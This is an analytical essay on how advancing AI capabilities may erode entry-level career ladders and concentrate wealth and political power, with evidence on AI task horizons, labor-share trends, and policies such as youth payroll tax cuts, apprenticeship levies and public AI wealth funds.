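The trend in METR's AI time horizons is more reliable than the exact values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the two steps are the same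 size on METR's chart.

Figures from everyday work at AI companies are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which adds that researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

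Reliability is the main weakness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts of the length of task agents can complete at an 80% success rate with OpenAI's data. A projection based on METR's measure gave 26.7 hours for September, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. Some of the tasks people give agents may be impossible, which would understate the agents' ability. Employers can also accept a high failure rate from cheap agents if a senior employee checks the results. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

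Whether AI is replacing senior workers depends more on how good its judgment is. Designing experiments is senior work in most laboratories, and *TasteVal* (Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. On eight open-ended AI research problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's result with less than half the computing power. The margin of error is wide, and the expert may have needed from 1.15 to 4.37 times as much computing power as the model, but each of the model's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as a human expert's.

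However, the test supplied the research problem, and models are weaker at deciding which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 77% of the time and guessing would give 50%. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Within a year, newer models have moved from clearly below the required standard to borderline.

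AI can do some senior work before it can do some junior work. It has solved famous open problems in mathematics that only the best senior researchers would have attempted, yet it still fails at routine jobs that depend on knowing a particular company's systems. Senior workers whose work has checkable answers may therefore lose their advantage before junior workers whose work depends on knowing their company.

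Current hiring looks like scenario A, because junior employment has fallen and senior employment hasn't. But AI is improving much faster than seniors are becoming scarce, which points toward scenario B.

Forecasts differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) when AI would outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). If it happens this century, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster said 2047. A lawyer who is 35 in 2026 will be 59 in 2050, so under the median expert forecast they would have most of a career to profit from scarcity. But AI could overtake lawyers long before it overtakes everyone else, and the institute collected these answers in April and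 May, before that autumn's results. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would give the same lawyer about four years.

### The labor share in 2026

The labor share of US income is falling, as would be expected if income were already moving to owners of capital. The International Business Times reported in December, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The share for the full year is on track to be below half for the first time since records began in 1929.

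This is consistent with scenario B but is weak evidence for it, because the American labor share has been drifting down since about 2000, long before generative AI. Economists still disagree about the reasons. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) emphasized the movement of labor-intensive production abroad. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor et al., 2020) found that sales had shifted toward very productive companies that spend little of their revenue on wages. Weaker unions may also have contributed.

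The 49.6% figure leaves out the self-employed, whose income is partly a return on their work. It also treats stock that a founder received at the start as capital, even if its value comes from the founder's later labor. And the share can fall without anyone losing a job if profits grow faster than pay.

A better test would compare industries. If AI is responsible, the labor share should have fallen most since 2023 in industries that use AI heavily, and it should have fallen there because firms need fewer people for the same output. In scenario A, the labor share might hardly fall, because some of the money firms save on juniors goes to seniors, whose pay also counts as labor income.

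### Wealth, markets and control

Three kinds of concentration are easy to confuse, and a policy that reduces one may not reduce the others. Wealth is concentrated when a few people own most assets. A market is concentrated when a few companies make most of the sales. Corporate control is concentrated when a few people make a company's decisions, whoever owns the shares.

Dario Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, focuses mainly on wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2% of US GDP, equivalent to roughly $600 billion now, and Amodei notes that Elon Musk has already passed that. More broadly, the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of the stock that households own.

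The market for AI models looks more competitive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. A company can't charge much for an ability that will soon be available elsewhere for the cost of running it. But running open-weight models still requires chips, electricity and data centers. If competition drives down the price of models, profits may move to the owners of those inputs instead of to workers. In scenario B, wealth could be extremely concentrated even if many AI companies competed fiercely.

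Control is the most concentrated of the three at several AI companies:

- Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk…* (2026). A separate trust, whose trustees can't directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board.
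- At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board, although it held only about a quarter of the equity after the company's 2025 restructuring.
- Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a narrow majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company.
- Musk's AI company, xAI, has been part of SpaceX, which he controls, since February 2026.

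People can give away wealth and still keep control. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to donate 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing their vote. Spreading AI companies' shares among millions of pension savers would do little to reduce founders' control if the founders kept special voting rights.

### Does wealth buy policy?

Step 5 requires economic winners to turn their gains into political power. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. They found that the preferences of average citizens had almost no separate influence on the outcome once they accounted for what affluent Americans and interest groups wanted.

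The rich and the middle class usually wanted the same thing, so the finding is less dramatic than it sounds. In *When Do the Rich Win?*, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) counted only 185 proposals on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53% of them, and the middle class on 47%.

These studies define "rich" as roughly the top tenth of earners, so they don't measure the influence of a few billionaires. They also don't cover narrow questions that most voters never hear about, such as the details of a licensing rule or a competition case. Established companies and professions may have their greatest influence on these questions, including on the rules that would keep newcomers out.

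### Why elites give up power

Amodei also repeats his earlier argument that democracy depends on people's economic value. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give the best-known theory of this kind in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), though they emphasize elites' fear of the public more than their need for its labor. In their account, elites extend the vote when they face a serious threat of revolution and can't credibly promise smaller concessions.

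Suppose that in a crisis, ordinary people could gain the equivalent of $5 billion a year from a revolution. The elite offers them $8 billion a year not to revolt. But crises happen only one year in four, and in calm years the elite can stop paying, so the promise is worth about $2 billion a year on average. People accept only if they get something that lasts, such as the vote, which lets them set taxes in calm years too.

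The elite can also use force. If democracy would cost it $8 billion a year and repression $12 billion, it gives people the vote. But if AI surveillance and automated weapons cut the cost of repression to $6 billion, it chooses repression instead. AI could therefore weaken democracy by making repression cheaper, even if everyone still has a job.

Some historical evidence supports this theory. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, 2014) found that European countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries, which would have alarmed their own elites. But Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that demands for democracy often came from newly rich groups who wanted to protect their property from the state. If they are right, democracy never depended only on the poor's ability to threaten a revolution,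 and losing that ability would matter less than the theory implies.

The ability to replace workers with AI, which limits wages in Restrepo's model, also limits the damage workers can do by striking. If an employer can replace each striker with AI for $100 a day, a strike by 1,000 workers costs it about $100,000 a day. If it cannot replace them and each produces $1,000 of profit a day, the strike costs it $1 million a day.

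### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, applies this reasoning to career ladders. They expect "pyramid replacement", in which firms stop hiring at the bottom, then cut the middle, and finally replace people near the top. The payroll records fit the first stage but don't show the later ones. Amazon's cuts in 2025, however, began in the middle.

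Drago and Laine compare the possible political effects of AI to the resource curse. A government that gets its money from oil has less reason to educate its people or listen to them than one that taxes their wages. If AI companies produced most of the income, governments might treat citizens the same way. More than 80% of US federal revenue now comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, so the change in where revenue comes from would be large.

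The comparison between AI and oil is weaker than it first seems. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals generally didn't make them less democratic. Many oil dictatorships were dictatorships before they had oil. The rich countries that lead in AI already have elections, courts and tax offices. But AI might replace most of a country's workers, police and soldiers, which oil never did.

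In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose power to AI without anyone seizing it. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, each institution can become less responsive to what people want. The problem also spreads between institutions. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying for weaker rules, which then help it replace more workers.

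The weak point of "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) is its assumption that institutions serve people mostly because they need them. Shareholders control companies through law, and voters without jobs can still remove governments. AI could also help ordinary people by reading legislation for them or exposing corruption. The paper replies that laws depend on people having influence, and that any company or country that insisted on slower human decisions would fall behind its competitors. Nobody has observed the whole process, so it is plausible but not established.

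### Voters who don't work

Retired people are evidence that a group can keep political power without working. Most Americans over 65 have no job, but about three quarters of them vote, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. Politicians rarely risk cutting their pensions.

Older Americans' political power came partly from public benefits, not just from their earlier work. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) shows that they became much more politically active as Social Security, the public pension system, expanded. The program gave them an income, free time and a shared interest to defend. People who lost their jobs to AI could become a similar group if they received a large benefit early enough, and in a democracy they might be a majority of voters.

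Retired people have allies that a permanently jobless population wouldn't. Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and many have parents who depend on the money. Few owners of AI companies expect to live on a basic income. A jobless majority would have to rely on votes alone, against owners who could threaten to move their data centers abroad. Voting would protect that majority best if taxes on capital and rules about control were in place before wages lost their importance.

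### Cause or early sign?

In one scenario, the loss of career ladders causes economic power to concentrate. Senior workers gain because nobody is training their successors, so restoring junior jobs would remove their advantage. In another scenario, AI causes both the loss of career ladders and the concentration of power by replacing junior workers first and senior workers later. A law that saved every entry-level job would then only delay the shift of income to capital.

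Lost junior jobs also probably can't directly explain much of the change in the labor share, because the sums are too small. If American employers eliminated one million entry-level jobs that paid $60,000 each, and all the money went to owners, the shift would be $60 billion a year, or about 0.2% of national income. A fall of several percentage points would require far more than the loss of entry-level jobs.

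Career ladders could still affect how much power concentrates in scenario B. People who have learned a profession can start a competing firm, work for a regulator or tell a court that an AI company's claims are false. If only the company's own staff understand its AI system's legal or financial work, outsiders have to rely on the company's account of it. Bottom-up replacement may also make resistance harder, because graduates who were never hired have no workplace in which to organize, and the senior workers who do have one may be doing well enough that they have little reason to resist.

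The order of events can help show whether the loss of entry-level jobs was a cause of concentrated economic power or an early sign that AI was replacing the whole profession. It was a cause if senior pay rises for years after junior hiring falls, then returns to its old ratio to junior pay when firms resume training. It was an early sign if senior hiring and pay start to fall soon after junior hiring does, in the same occupations.

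## Policies to keep entry-level training alive, and how they have performed

Governments can try to save junior jobs before they know whether losing them causes economic power to concentrate. A subsidy can make juniors cheaper to employ where they cost more than they produce, and a levy or a contract can spread the cost of training where firms fear that competitors will hire away their trainees. Schools, hospitals and charities can also do some of the training.

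### Sweden's tax cut for young workers

Swedish employers pay a payroll tax of about 31% on top of each wage. In July 2007 the government lowered it for young workers, and by 2009 the rate was 15.49% for everyone turning 26 or younger that year:

saving = (31.42 − 15.49) ÷ 131.42 = 12% of the cost of a young worker

*Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) found that a payroll tax cut for young workers did not raise their take-home pay relative to that of slightly older workers, so employers kept the saving. Employers received the cut automatically, even for young people they already employed.

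*Do Payroll Tax Cuts Raise Youth Employment?* (Egebark and Kaunitz, 2013) compared workers just below and just above the age limit for a payroll tax cut. Employment of 19- to 25-year-olds rose by about 2% in 2007–2008, or 6,000 to 10,000 jobs. Each additional job cost the government about $180,000 a year in lost revenue, more than four times the cost of employing the worker.

A simpler subsidy shows why the cost can be so high. Suppose a government pays $10,000 for each of 100 junior hires, 80 of which would have happened anyway. It spends $1 million and gets 20 additional jobs:

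cost per additional job = subsidy per hire ÷ additional share of hires = $10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000

The Swedish tax cut looks better over a longer period. *Hysteresis from Employer Subsidies* (Saez, Schoefer and Seim, 2019) tracks its effects until 2018, after a new government had repealed it in 2015–2016. Relative to 35- to 40-year-olds, the employment rate of 20- to 26-year-olds was above its pre-reform level by 2.3 percentage points in 2010–2013, 4.4 points in 2014–2015, and 6.3 points after the repeal. Counting the later gains reduces the cost of one job for one year from about $114,000 to $59,000.

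About half of the jobs in that calculation came after the repeal, when anything else that helped young workers would also count in the policy's favor. For 2010–2015 alone, the cost is about $88,000. Young people's employment also rises faster than older people's when the economy recovers. After adjusting for this, Saez and colleagues found an effect of just over three points that persisted after the repeal but stopped growing. Egebark and Kaunitz (2018), in *Payroll taxes and youth labor demand*, found little evidence that the effect lasted once workers became too old for the subsidy, but their data ended in 2011, before most of the lasting gains appeared.

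The effect may have lasted because employers learned that young workers were better than they had assumed. Fewer job advertisements set a minimum age after the reform, and the number didn't rise again when the subsidy ended, although a 2009 law against discrimination could also explain this. A temporary subsidy can correct a mistaken belief about young workers, but it would do less to change the mind of an employer who correctly believes that software does a junior's tasks for less money.

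The tax cut did little for some of the people who most needed a first job. Egebark and Kaunitz found no effect in 2007–2008 for young immigrants, whose employment rate was 20 percentage points below average, and little sign of an effect for 25-year-olds who had recently been unemployed. But the later gains were largest in regions with high youth unemployment. Those gains came mostly from firms keeping young employees longer rather than hiring more of them, which helps people complete their training but does less for those still looking for a first job.

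### France's one-year hiring credit

France subsidized jobs much more cheaply during the 2009 recession. In December 2008 it announced that firms with fewer than ten employees would pay no employer social contributions on new minimum-wage hires until the end of 2009. This cut the cost of such a worker by 12%, the same reduction as in Sweden. The relief shrank as wages rose and ended at 1.6 times the minimum wage.

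*The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits* (Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon, 2017) compared firms just below the hiring credit's size limit with firms just above it. The credit raised employment growth at eligible firms by 0.8 percentage points in a year. It cost the government about €700 a month for each additional job, a quarter of the cost of employing someone, but welfare savings were about as large, so the net cost was close to zero.

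The credit was cheap because it was temporary and took employers by surprise. By November 2009 it covered only 26% of employees at the firms that used it, all of them recent hires. A permanent credit would eventually cover jobs throughout the workforce, and Cahuc and colleagues estimate that each additional job would then cost 97% of a wage (about 25% ÷ 0.26). If every firm could claim it and wages were free to rise, the figure would be 217%. In a summary for VoxEU, they advise against permanent credits in such conditions.

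This is discouraging if AI takes over junior tasks permanently, because a one-year credit won't bring them back. The French evidence also covers low-wage jobs, some on contracts as short as a month, rather than the first years of a profession.

A subsidy the size of Sweden's would also be too small for many professional jobs. In the earlier example of contract review with strong AI, the law firm lost $115,000 on each graduate it trained. A 12% saving on a $90,000 salary would offset about $22,000 of that loss over the two unprofitable years. Subsidies like these can save a junior job only if the employer was already close to offering it.

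### Apprenticeships and the British levy

In Germany, employers, apprentices and the state share the cost of apprenticeship training. Apprentices accept a low wage, and the state pays for vocational school. In *Cost and Benefit of Apprenticeship Training* (2009), Regina Dionisius, Samuel Muehlemann and colleagues compared German firms with Swiss ones. A three-year apprenticeship cost the average German firm about €22,600 more than the apprentice produced, while the average Swiss firm made a net gain of €2,700. Much of the difference arose because Swiss apprentices spent more of their time on productive work.

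AI could make apprenticeships more expensive for firms by taking over the productive work that apprentices do. German firms may be more willing to keep training apprentices than Swiss firms that are used to breaking even. But a firm that trains at a loss because it expects to keep the skilled workers will lose that reason if AI can soon replace them too.

Since April 2017, British employers with a wage bill above £3 million have paid a levy of 0.5% on the excess to fund apprenticeships, whether or not they train any apprentices. They can use the money to train apprentices but not to pay their wages, and they lose whatever they don't spend by the deadline.

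A levy like this can favor people who already have jobs. Suppose a firm has £14,000 in its levy account. It can send a manager on a course that counts as an apprenticeship, at no further cost, or it can train a school-leaver, whom it must also pay £20,000 a year. Alison Wolf, an expert on British skills policy, told the New Statesman (2026) that companies "tie themselves up in knots" to spend levy money on training they would rather organize differently.

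The number of people starting apprenticeships fell by a fifth between 2015/16 and 2018/19, according to NFER, an education research foundation. At small and medium-sized firms it fell by 43%, from 246,830 to 141,210. Meanwhile, large employers rapidly expanded higher-level programs aimed at older apprentices. Other new rules took effect at about the same time as the apprenticeship levy, so the levy may not have caused the whole fall.

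The Social Market Foundation's *Saving apprenticeships* (2025) argues that this shift wasted money, because apprenticeships bring larger returns for young people and new entrants than for established employees. It also reports that apprenticeships had declined more in poorer areas. The levy was intended to stop firms from relying on one another's training, but it moved money away from the people most likely to need a first job.

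The government has started to reverse this. Since January 2026 it has stopped paying for most master's-level apprenticeships for people over 21. For eligible apprentices aged 16 to 24, it covers the full cost of training and assessment, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor backs young people into work by supporting jobs* (2026). It also plans to spend £100 million over two years, starting in spring 2027, on local services that match young people with small employers. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) proposes paying small and medium-sized firms £3,000 for each apprentice under 25, which would help with the wages that levy money can't cover.

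### Contracts that make trainees pay for leaving

A firm can also protect its investment in training by making trainees repay the cost if they leave early. In theory, this solves Becker's problem without public money and lets people without savings train first and pay later.

The contracts keep people in their jobs. In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (2017), Mitchell Hoffman and Stephen Burks studied a large American trucking firm that introduced the contracts at different times in different places. Drivers who had signed one were less likely to quit after training.

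Repayment agreements can also trap workers in bad jobs. In a 2022 lawsuit, a former PetSmart dog groomer alleged that the company had demanded $5,000 for training and $500 for tools because she left within two years. She said much of the training consisted of grooming paying customers' pets. An employer with a contract like this has less reason to raise pay or improve conditions, because quitting is so expensive for workers.

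California has banned most new training repayment agreements since January 2026, with exceptions that include approved apprenticeships. A fairer contract would charge no more than the training cost, reduce the debt each month and cancel it if the employer dismisses the worker. It could also tie repayments to the worker's later income, so that the employer or lender bears some of the risk that AI makes the new skill worthless. A trainee with a fixed debt would still owe the full amount if that happened.

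### Training outside the firm

The best evidence on helping people into better careers comes from American programs that train low-income workers for particular industries. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of four such programs. Participants' earnings rose by 12–34% after training, mainly because they got jobs in better-paid occupations and industries rather than because more of them worked.

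One of the programs, Year Up, comes close to replacing an entry-level job. It gives 18- to 24-year-olds six months of classes followed by a six-month internship in a field such as IT or finance. It cost about $28,000 per person, and participants later earned around $7,000 a year more than the control group, enough to match the cost in four years. Employers paid more than half of the cost in fees for their interns. If AI does the interns' work, the program may lose those fees just when more people need it.

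These programs are also selective. In WorkAdvance, for example, only about one in five applicants met the requirements and entered the trial, so a larger program that admitted everyone might achieve less. Training also cannot create employer demand for the trainees. The University of Bath's *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* makes this argument about the United Kingdom, where vacancies fell to 707,000 in May–July 2026, the lowest in more than five years.

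Medicine shows that governments can pay for professional training on a large scale. American doctors must spend several years as hospital residents after medical school. The federal government spent about $14.5 billion on this training in 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office, so hospitals don't have to cover the whole cost from residents' work. But public funding can also limit the number of training places. In 1997 Congress capped how many residents Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, would pay for at most hospitals, and it has added few places since.

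Funding a training place doesn't guarantee that the trainee will learn the work. The surgical residents in Beane's study had places at good hospitals but got little practice once surgeons began operating with robots. A government that paid law firms to employ juniors could end up with juniors who learn just as little, unless it also checked what work they did and how often a senior reviewed it.

AI could provide some of that practice cheaply. A law graduate might negotiate a hundred contracts against an AI opponent and get comments on each one. The small medical trials described earlier suggest that practice with AI guidance can teach a manual skill, but nobody has shown that it can replace the first years of a professional career. Employers may also be unwilling or unable to count such practice as experience. American airlines generally can't hire a pilot with fewer than 1,500 flight hours,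 and only a small part of those can come from a simulator.

### Employers that have rebuilt junior jobs

IBM announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year. It rewrote the jobs so that junior programmers would do less routine coding and spend more time with customers, and junior human-resources staff would step in when a chatbot failed. The company did not say how many people it had hired before, so outsiders cannot tell how many it planned to hire.

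In 2025 the law firm Ropes & Gray began letting first-year associates meet up to a fifth of their 1,900-hour billable requirement with time spent learning to use AI. At $400 an hour, the full 380 hours could have brought in $152,000 per associate, if clients had been willing to pay for them. The policy is a real commitment to training, but it covers learning to use AI rather than learning to practice law.

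Many other hiring promises are harder to assess. *Economic Watch* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the online retailer JD.com had announced 25,000 openings, Tencent planned to recruit more than 8,000 people and ByteDance was hiring about 7,000. The article doesn't separate beginners from experienced staff or subtract departures. In September 2026 British retailers set a target of 100,000 jobs for young people, according to the government announcement *Retailers target 100,000 jobs for young people*, but shop jobs won't replace the missing places in law or accounting.

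Surveys suggest that these employers are exceptions. Lancaster University's *Employers call youth worklessness a national crisis* reports that 46% of large British employers had cut entry-level roles in the past year, compared with 24% of small ones. Large employers were also more likely to say that AI or automation had reduced such roles (60% compared with 24%). These are employers' own explanations, and some may blame technology for cuts they made to save money.

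A company that wanted to prove its redesign worked could publish each year how many juniors it employs, how many have qualified for senior work, and how many left before qualifying, which an announcement of new openings doesn't show.

### Government measures in force in December 2026

Britain has some of the largest new programs, but they target long-term unemployment rather than jobs exposed to AI. Since June 30, 2026, employers have been able to claim £3,000 for hiring someone aged 18 to 24 who has been unemployed and on Universal Credit, the main welfare benefit, for at least six months. They get £1,800 after six weeks and £1,200 after 18 weeks, according to a minister in UK Parliament's *Youth Guarantee* (2026). In mid-November the government still had no complete count of awards.

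The grant is meant to support up to 60,000 jobs over three years, according to the official guidance, *Youth Jobs Grant*. If four out of five of those jobs would have existed anyway, each additional job would cost £15,000. Limiting the grant to people who have been out of work for months should reduce spending on jobs that would have existed anyway, but an employer might hire an eligible applicant instead of another young person. The limit also excludes a graduate who has just been rejected by every accounting firm they applied to.

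The Jobs Guarantee goes further by paying the whole wage. The Department for Work and Pensions' *90,000 young people furthest from work to be given guaranteed job* (2026) describes six-month jobs of up to 25 hours a week at the minimum wage, available throughout Great Britain from the end of November. At £12.71 an hour, the rate for people aged 21 and over, the wages come to about £8,300 per place. Young people currently qualify after claiming benefits and looking for work for 18 months, but from April 2027 they will qualify after 12 months.

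An earlier British program, the Future Jobs Fund, offered similar six-month jobs from 2009 to 2011, and its results suggest that such jobs can help. A 2012 government evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in an unsubsidized job than similar people who hadn't taken part. However, the study didn't assign places at random, and getting any job is much easier than starting a professional career.

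Only one of these British measures, the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, is mainly about AI and entry-level work. It brings together government, employers and unions, and has £20 million to study how junior jobs are changing and advise firms on redesigning them, according to Government Technology's *AI support & tech training for young people*. It launched in June 2026 and has no measured effect on hiring yet. Parliament may next consider a broader legal guarantee of opportunity for young people, proposed in a review by the former minister Alan Milburn. The government has endorsed that proposal but has not decided on his proposed changes to benefits, according to EconoTimes' *Britain Backs Youth Opportunity and Support Guarantees, Leaves Benefits Open* (2026).

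Sweden has brought back its payroll tax cut in a smaller form. From April 2026 to September 2027, employers pay 20.81% instead of 31.42% on wages up to SEK 25,000 a month for workers aged 19 to 23, according to *Employer contributions*, a guide from the Swedish tax agency, Skatteverket. That reduces labor costs by about 8%. The wage limit directs the money toward low-paid jobs. The 18-month duration should keep the total cost down, but the earlier cut took six or seven years to reach its full effect.

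In Asia, governments have concentrated on internships and incentives for employers:

- Singapore opened a program in October 2025 with up to 800 traineeships for recent graduates, each lasting three to six months, and pays most of the trainees' allowance.
- China is running a national campaign of internships, training and job matching from July to December 2026, as Xinhua reports. The country expected 12.7 million new college graduates this year.
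- South Korea announced in June 2026 that companies' subsidies and access to public loans would depend partly on how many young people they hired, according to an editorial by Choi Jin-sook (2026) in the newspaper Financial News.

American states have done more to regulate or measure the problem than to pay for junior jobs. California restricts repayment agreements, and since March 2025 New York has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation played a part. A federal bill introduced in November 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner would make large employers report both layoffs caused by AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. The unfilled jobs matter more for career ladders, because the payroll data show that firms have mostly reduced hiring rather than laid off young staff.

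### If AI soon does senior work too

Training pays off only if people use the skill for long enough afterwards. If a government spends $100,000 to train someone whose work is then worth $25,000 more a year, it needs four years of that work to recover the money. The skill must therefore stay valuable for five years from the start if training takes one year, and for 14 years if it takes ten. This makes short programs like Year Up and the railroads' 18-month route to engineer safer investments than a traditional path to law partner.

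Long training can still be worthwhile as insurance. If a country stops training lawyers in 2027 because it expects AI to replace them, and the AI turns out to need expert supervision in 2035, the country can't produce experienced lawyers in a few months. Continuing to train a smaller number would cost money whether or not they were needed, but would limit the damage if they were. The argument is strongest for occupations where mistakes are serious and qualifying takes many years, such as surgery, and weakest where people can learn the work quickly if demand returns.

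These policies also differ in whether they reach people without connections. A general hiring subsidy lets the employer choose whom to hire, so a firm could claim it for a partner's relative. The British grants avoid much of this by requiring recruits to have spent months on benefits, but that also excludes most recent graduates. A government could instead require firms to advertise subsidized places publicly and use supervised tests to choose among applicants. Pallais's experiment suggests that firms should also publish an evaluation of each junior's work, so that those who aren't retained can show it to other employers.

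| Measure | Does it reach people without connections? | If AI soon does senior work |
|---|---|---|
| General wage subsidy | Only by chance, since employers choose | Still provides income and work experience, but needs permanent funding |
| Apprenticeship levy | Poorly in Britain, where it came to favor existing staff | Useful if the money can move quickly to other occupations |
| Repayment contract | Opens training to people without savings, but exposes them to debt | Harmful with a fixed debt, less so if repayments depend on income |
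| Training for a particular industry | Yes, though screening excludes many applicants | A short course limits the loss |
| Publicly funded residency | Partly, but only for people who have already got through medical school | Worth keeping where patients or the law still require a human doctor |
| Redesigned junior job | Depends on how the firm recruits | Lasts only while the new tasks still need a person |

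## Policies to spread ownership and political influence

If AI does senior work as well as junior work, learning a profession no longer gives people much bargaining power. Governments could still try to give them income and influence that don't depend on a job, for example through shares in AI companies, taxes on capital or seats on company boards. Alaska, Norway and Germany have tried versions of these policies, but only in economies that still relied on most people's work.

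### Dividends from a public fund

The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The payment is around $2,000 a person, or $3,900 for an average household, according to Peck (2023), in *When Governments Send Money, Do People Still Work?*

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) tested whether Alaska's annual dividend led people to stop working by comparing the state with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble it before the dividend began in 1982. The dividend had no effect on total employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have worked less, but residents also spent the money locally, which probably created jobs. A payment of $2,000 a year is too small to live on, so the result is weak evidence about the effects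 of a dividend large enough to replace a wage. Extra spending would also create fewer jobs if AI did most of the work.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend it pays residents. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment. The state supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend must compete with other spending in each year's budget, and by 2025 it had fallen to $1,000. The dividend shrank even though nearly every voter received it, so a large group of beneficiaries doesn't always protect a benefit as well as American pensioners have protected Social Security.

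Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year through the national budget, and the fund pays no dividends to individuals. It invests only abroad and can hold at most 10% of the votes in a listed company, which limits politicians' control over the companies it invests in. Norway built the fund partly by taxing oil profits at 78%, which is easier because oil fields can't move abroad. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from oil for the comparison to work.

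### What an AI fund could pay

Senator Bernie Sanders made the largest American proposal in June 2026. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, as Roll Call (2026) reported. The public would get half of the largest companies. His office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, takes its estimate of the fund's value from current share valuations. If the fund paid out 4% a year to about 270 million American adults, each would receive:

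$7 trillion × 0.04 ÷ 270 million = $1,037 a year

The same calculation for other amounts gives:

| Fund | Size | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 |
| 2% of a company worth $3 trillion | $60 billion | $9 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,037 |
| Fund needed to pay $20,000 | $135 trillion | $20,000 |

At current prices, even half of the AI industry is worth far too little to replace people's wages. Dividends would grow with the companies, which would probably be worth much more if AI replaced most workers. But fast-growing companies tend to reinvest their profits, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay dividends in the early years. Sanders's office argues that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people's dividends would still shrink.

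The bill would also have a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. This could end the founders' control of several AI companies, but a president with a friendly Senate could gain much of that control. Norway avoided this risk by keeping its stakes in companies small.

OpenAI has offered much less. It may give the government 5% of its shares and hopes other AI companies will do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* values that stake at $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would join.

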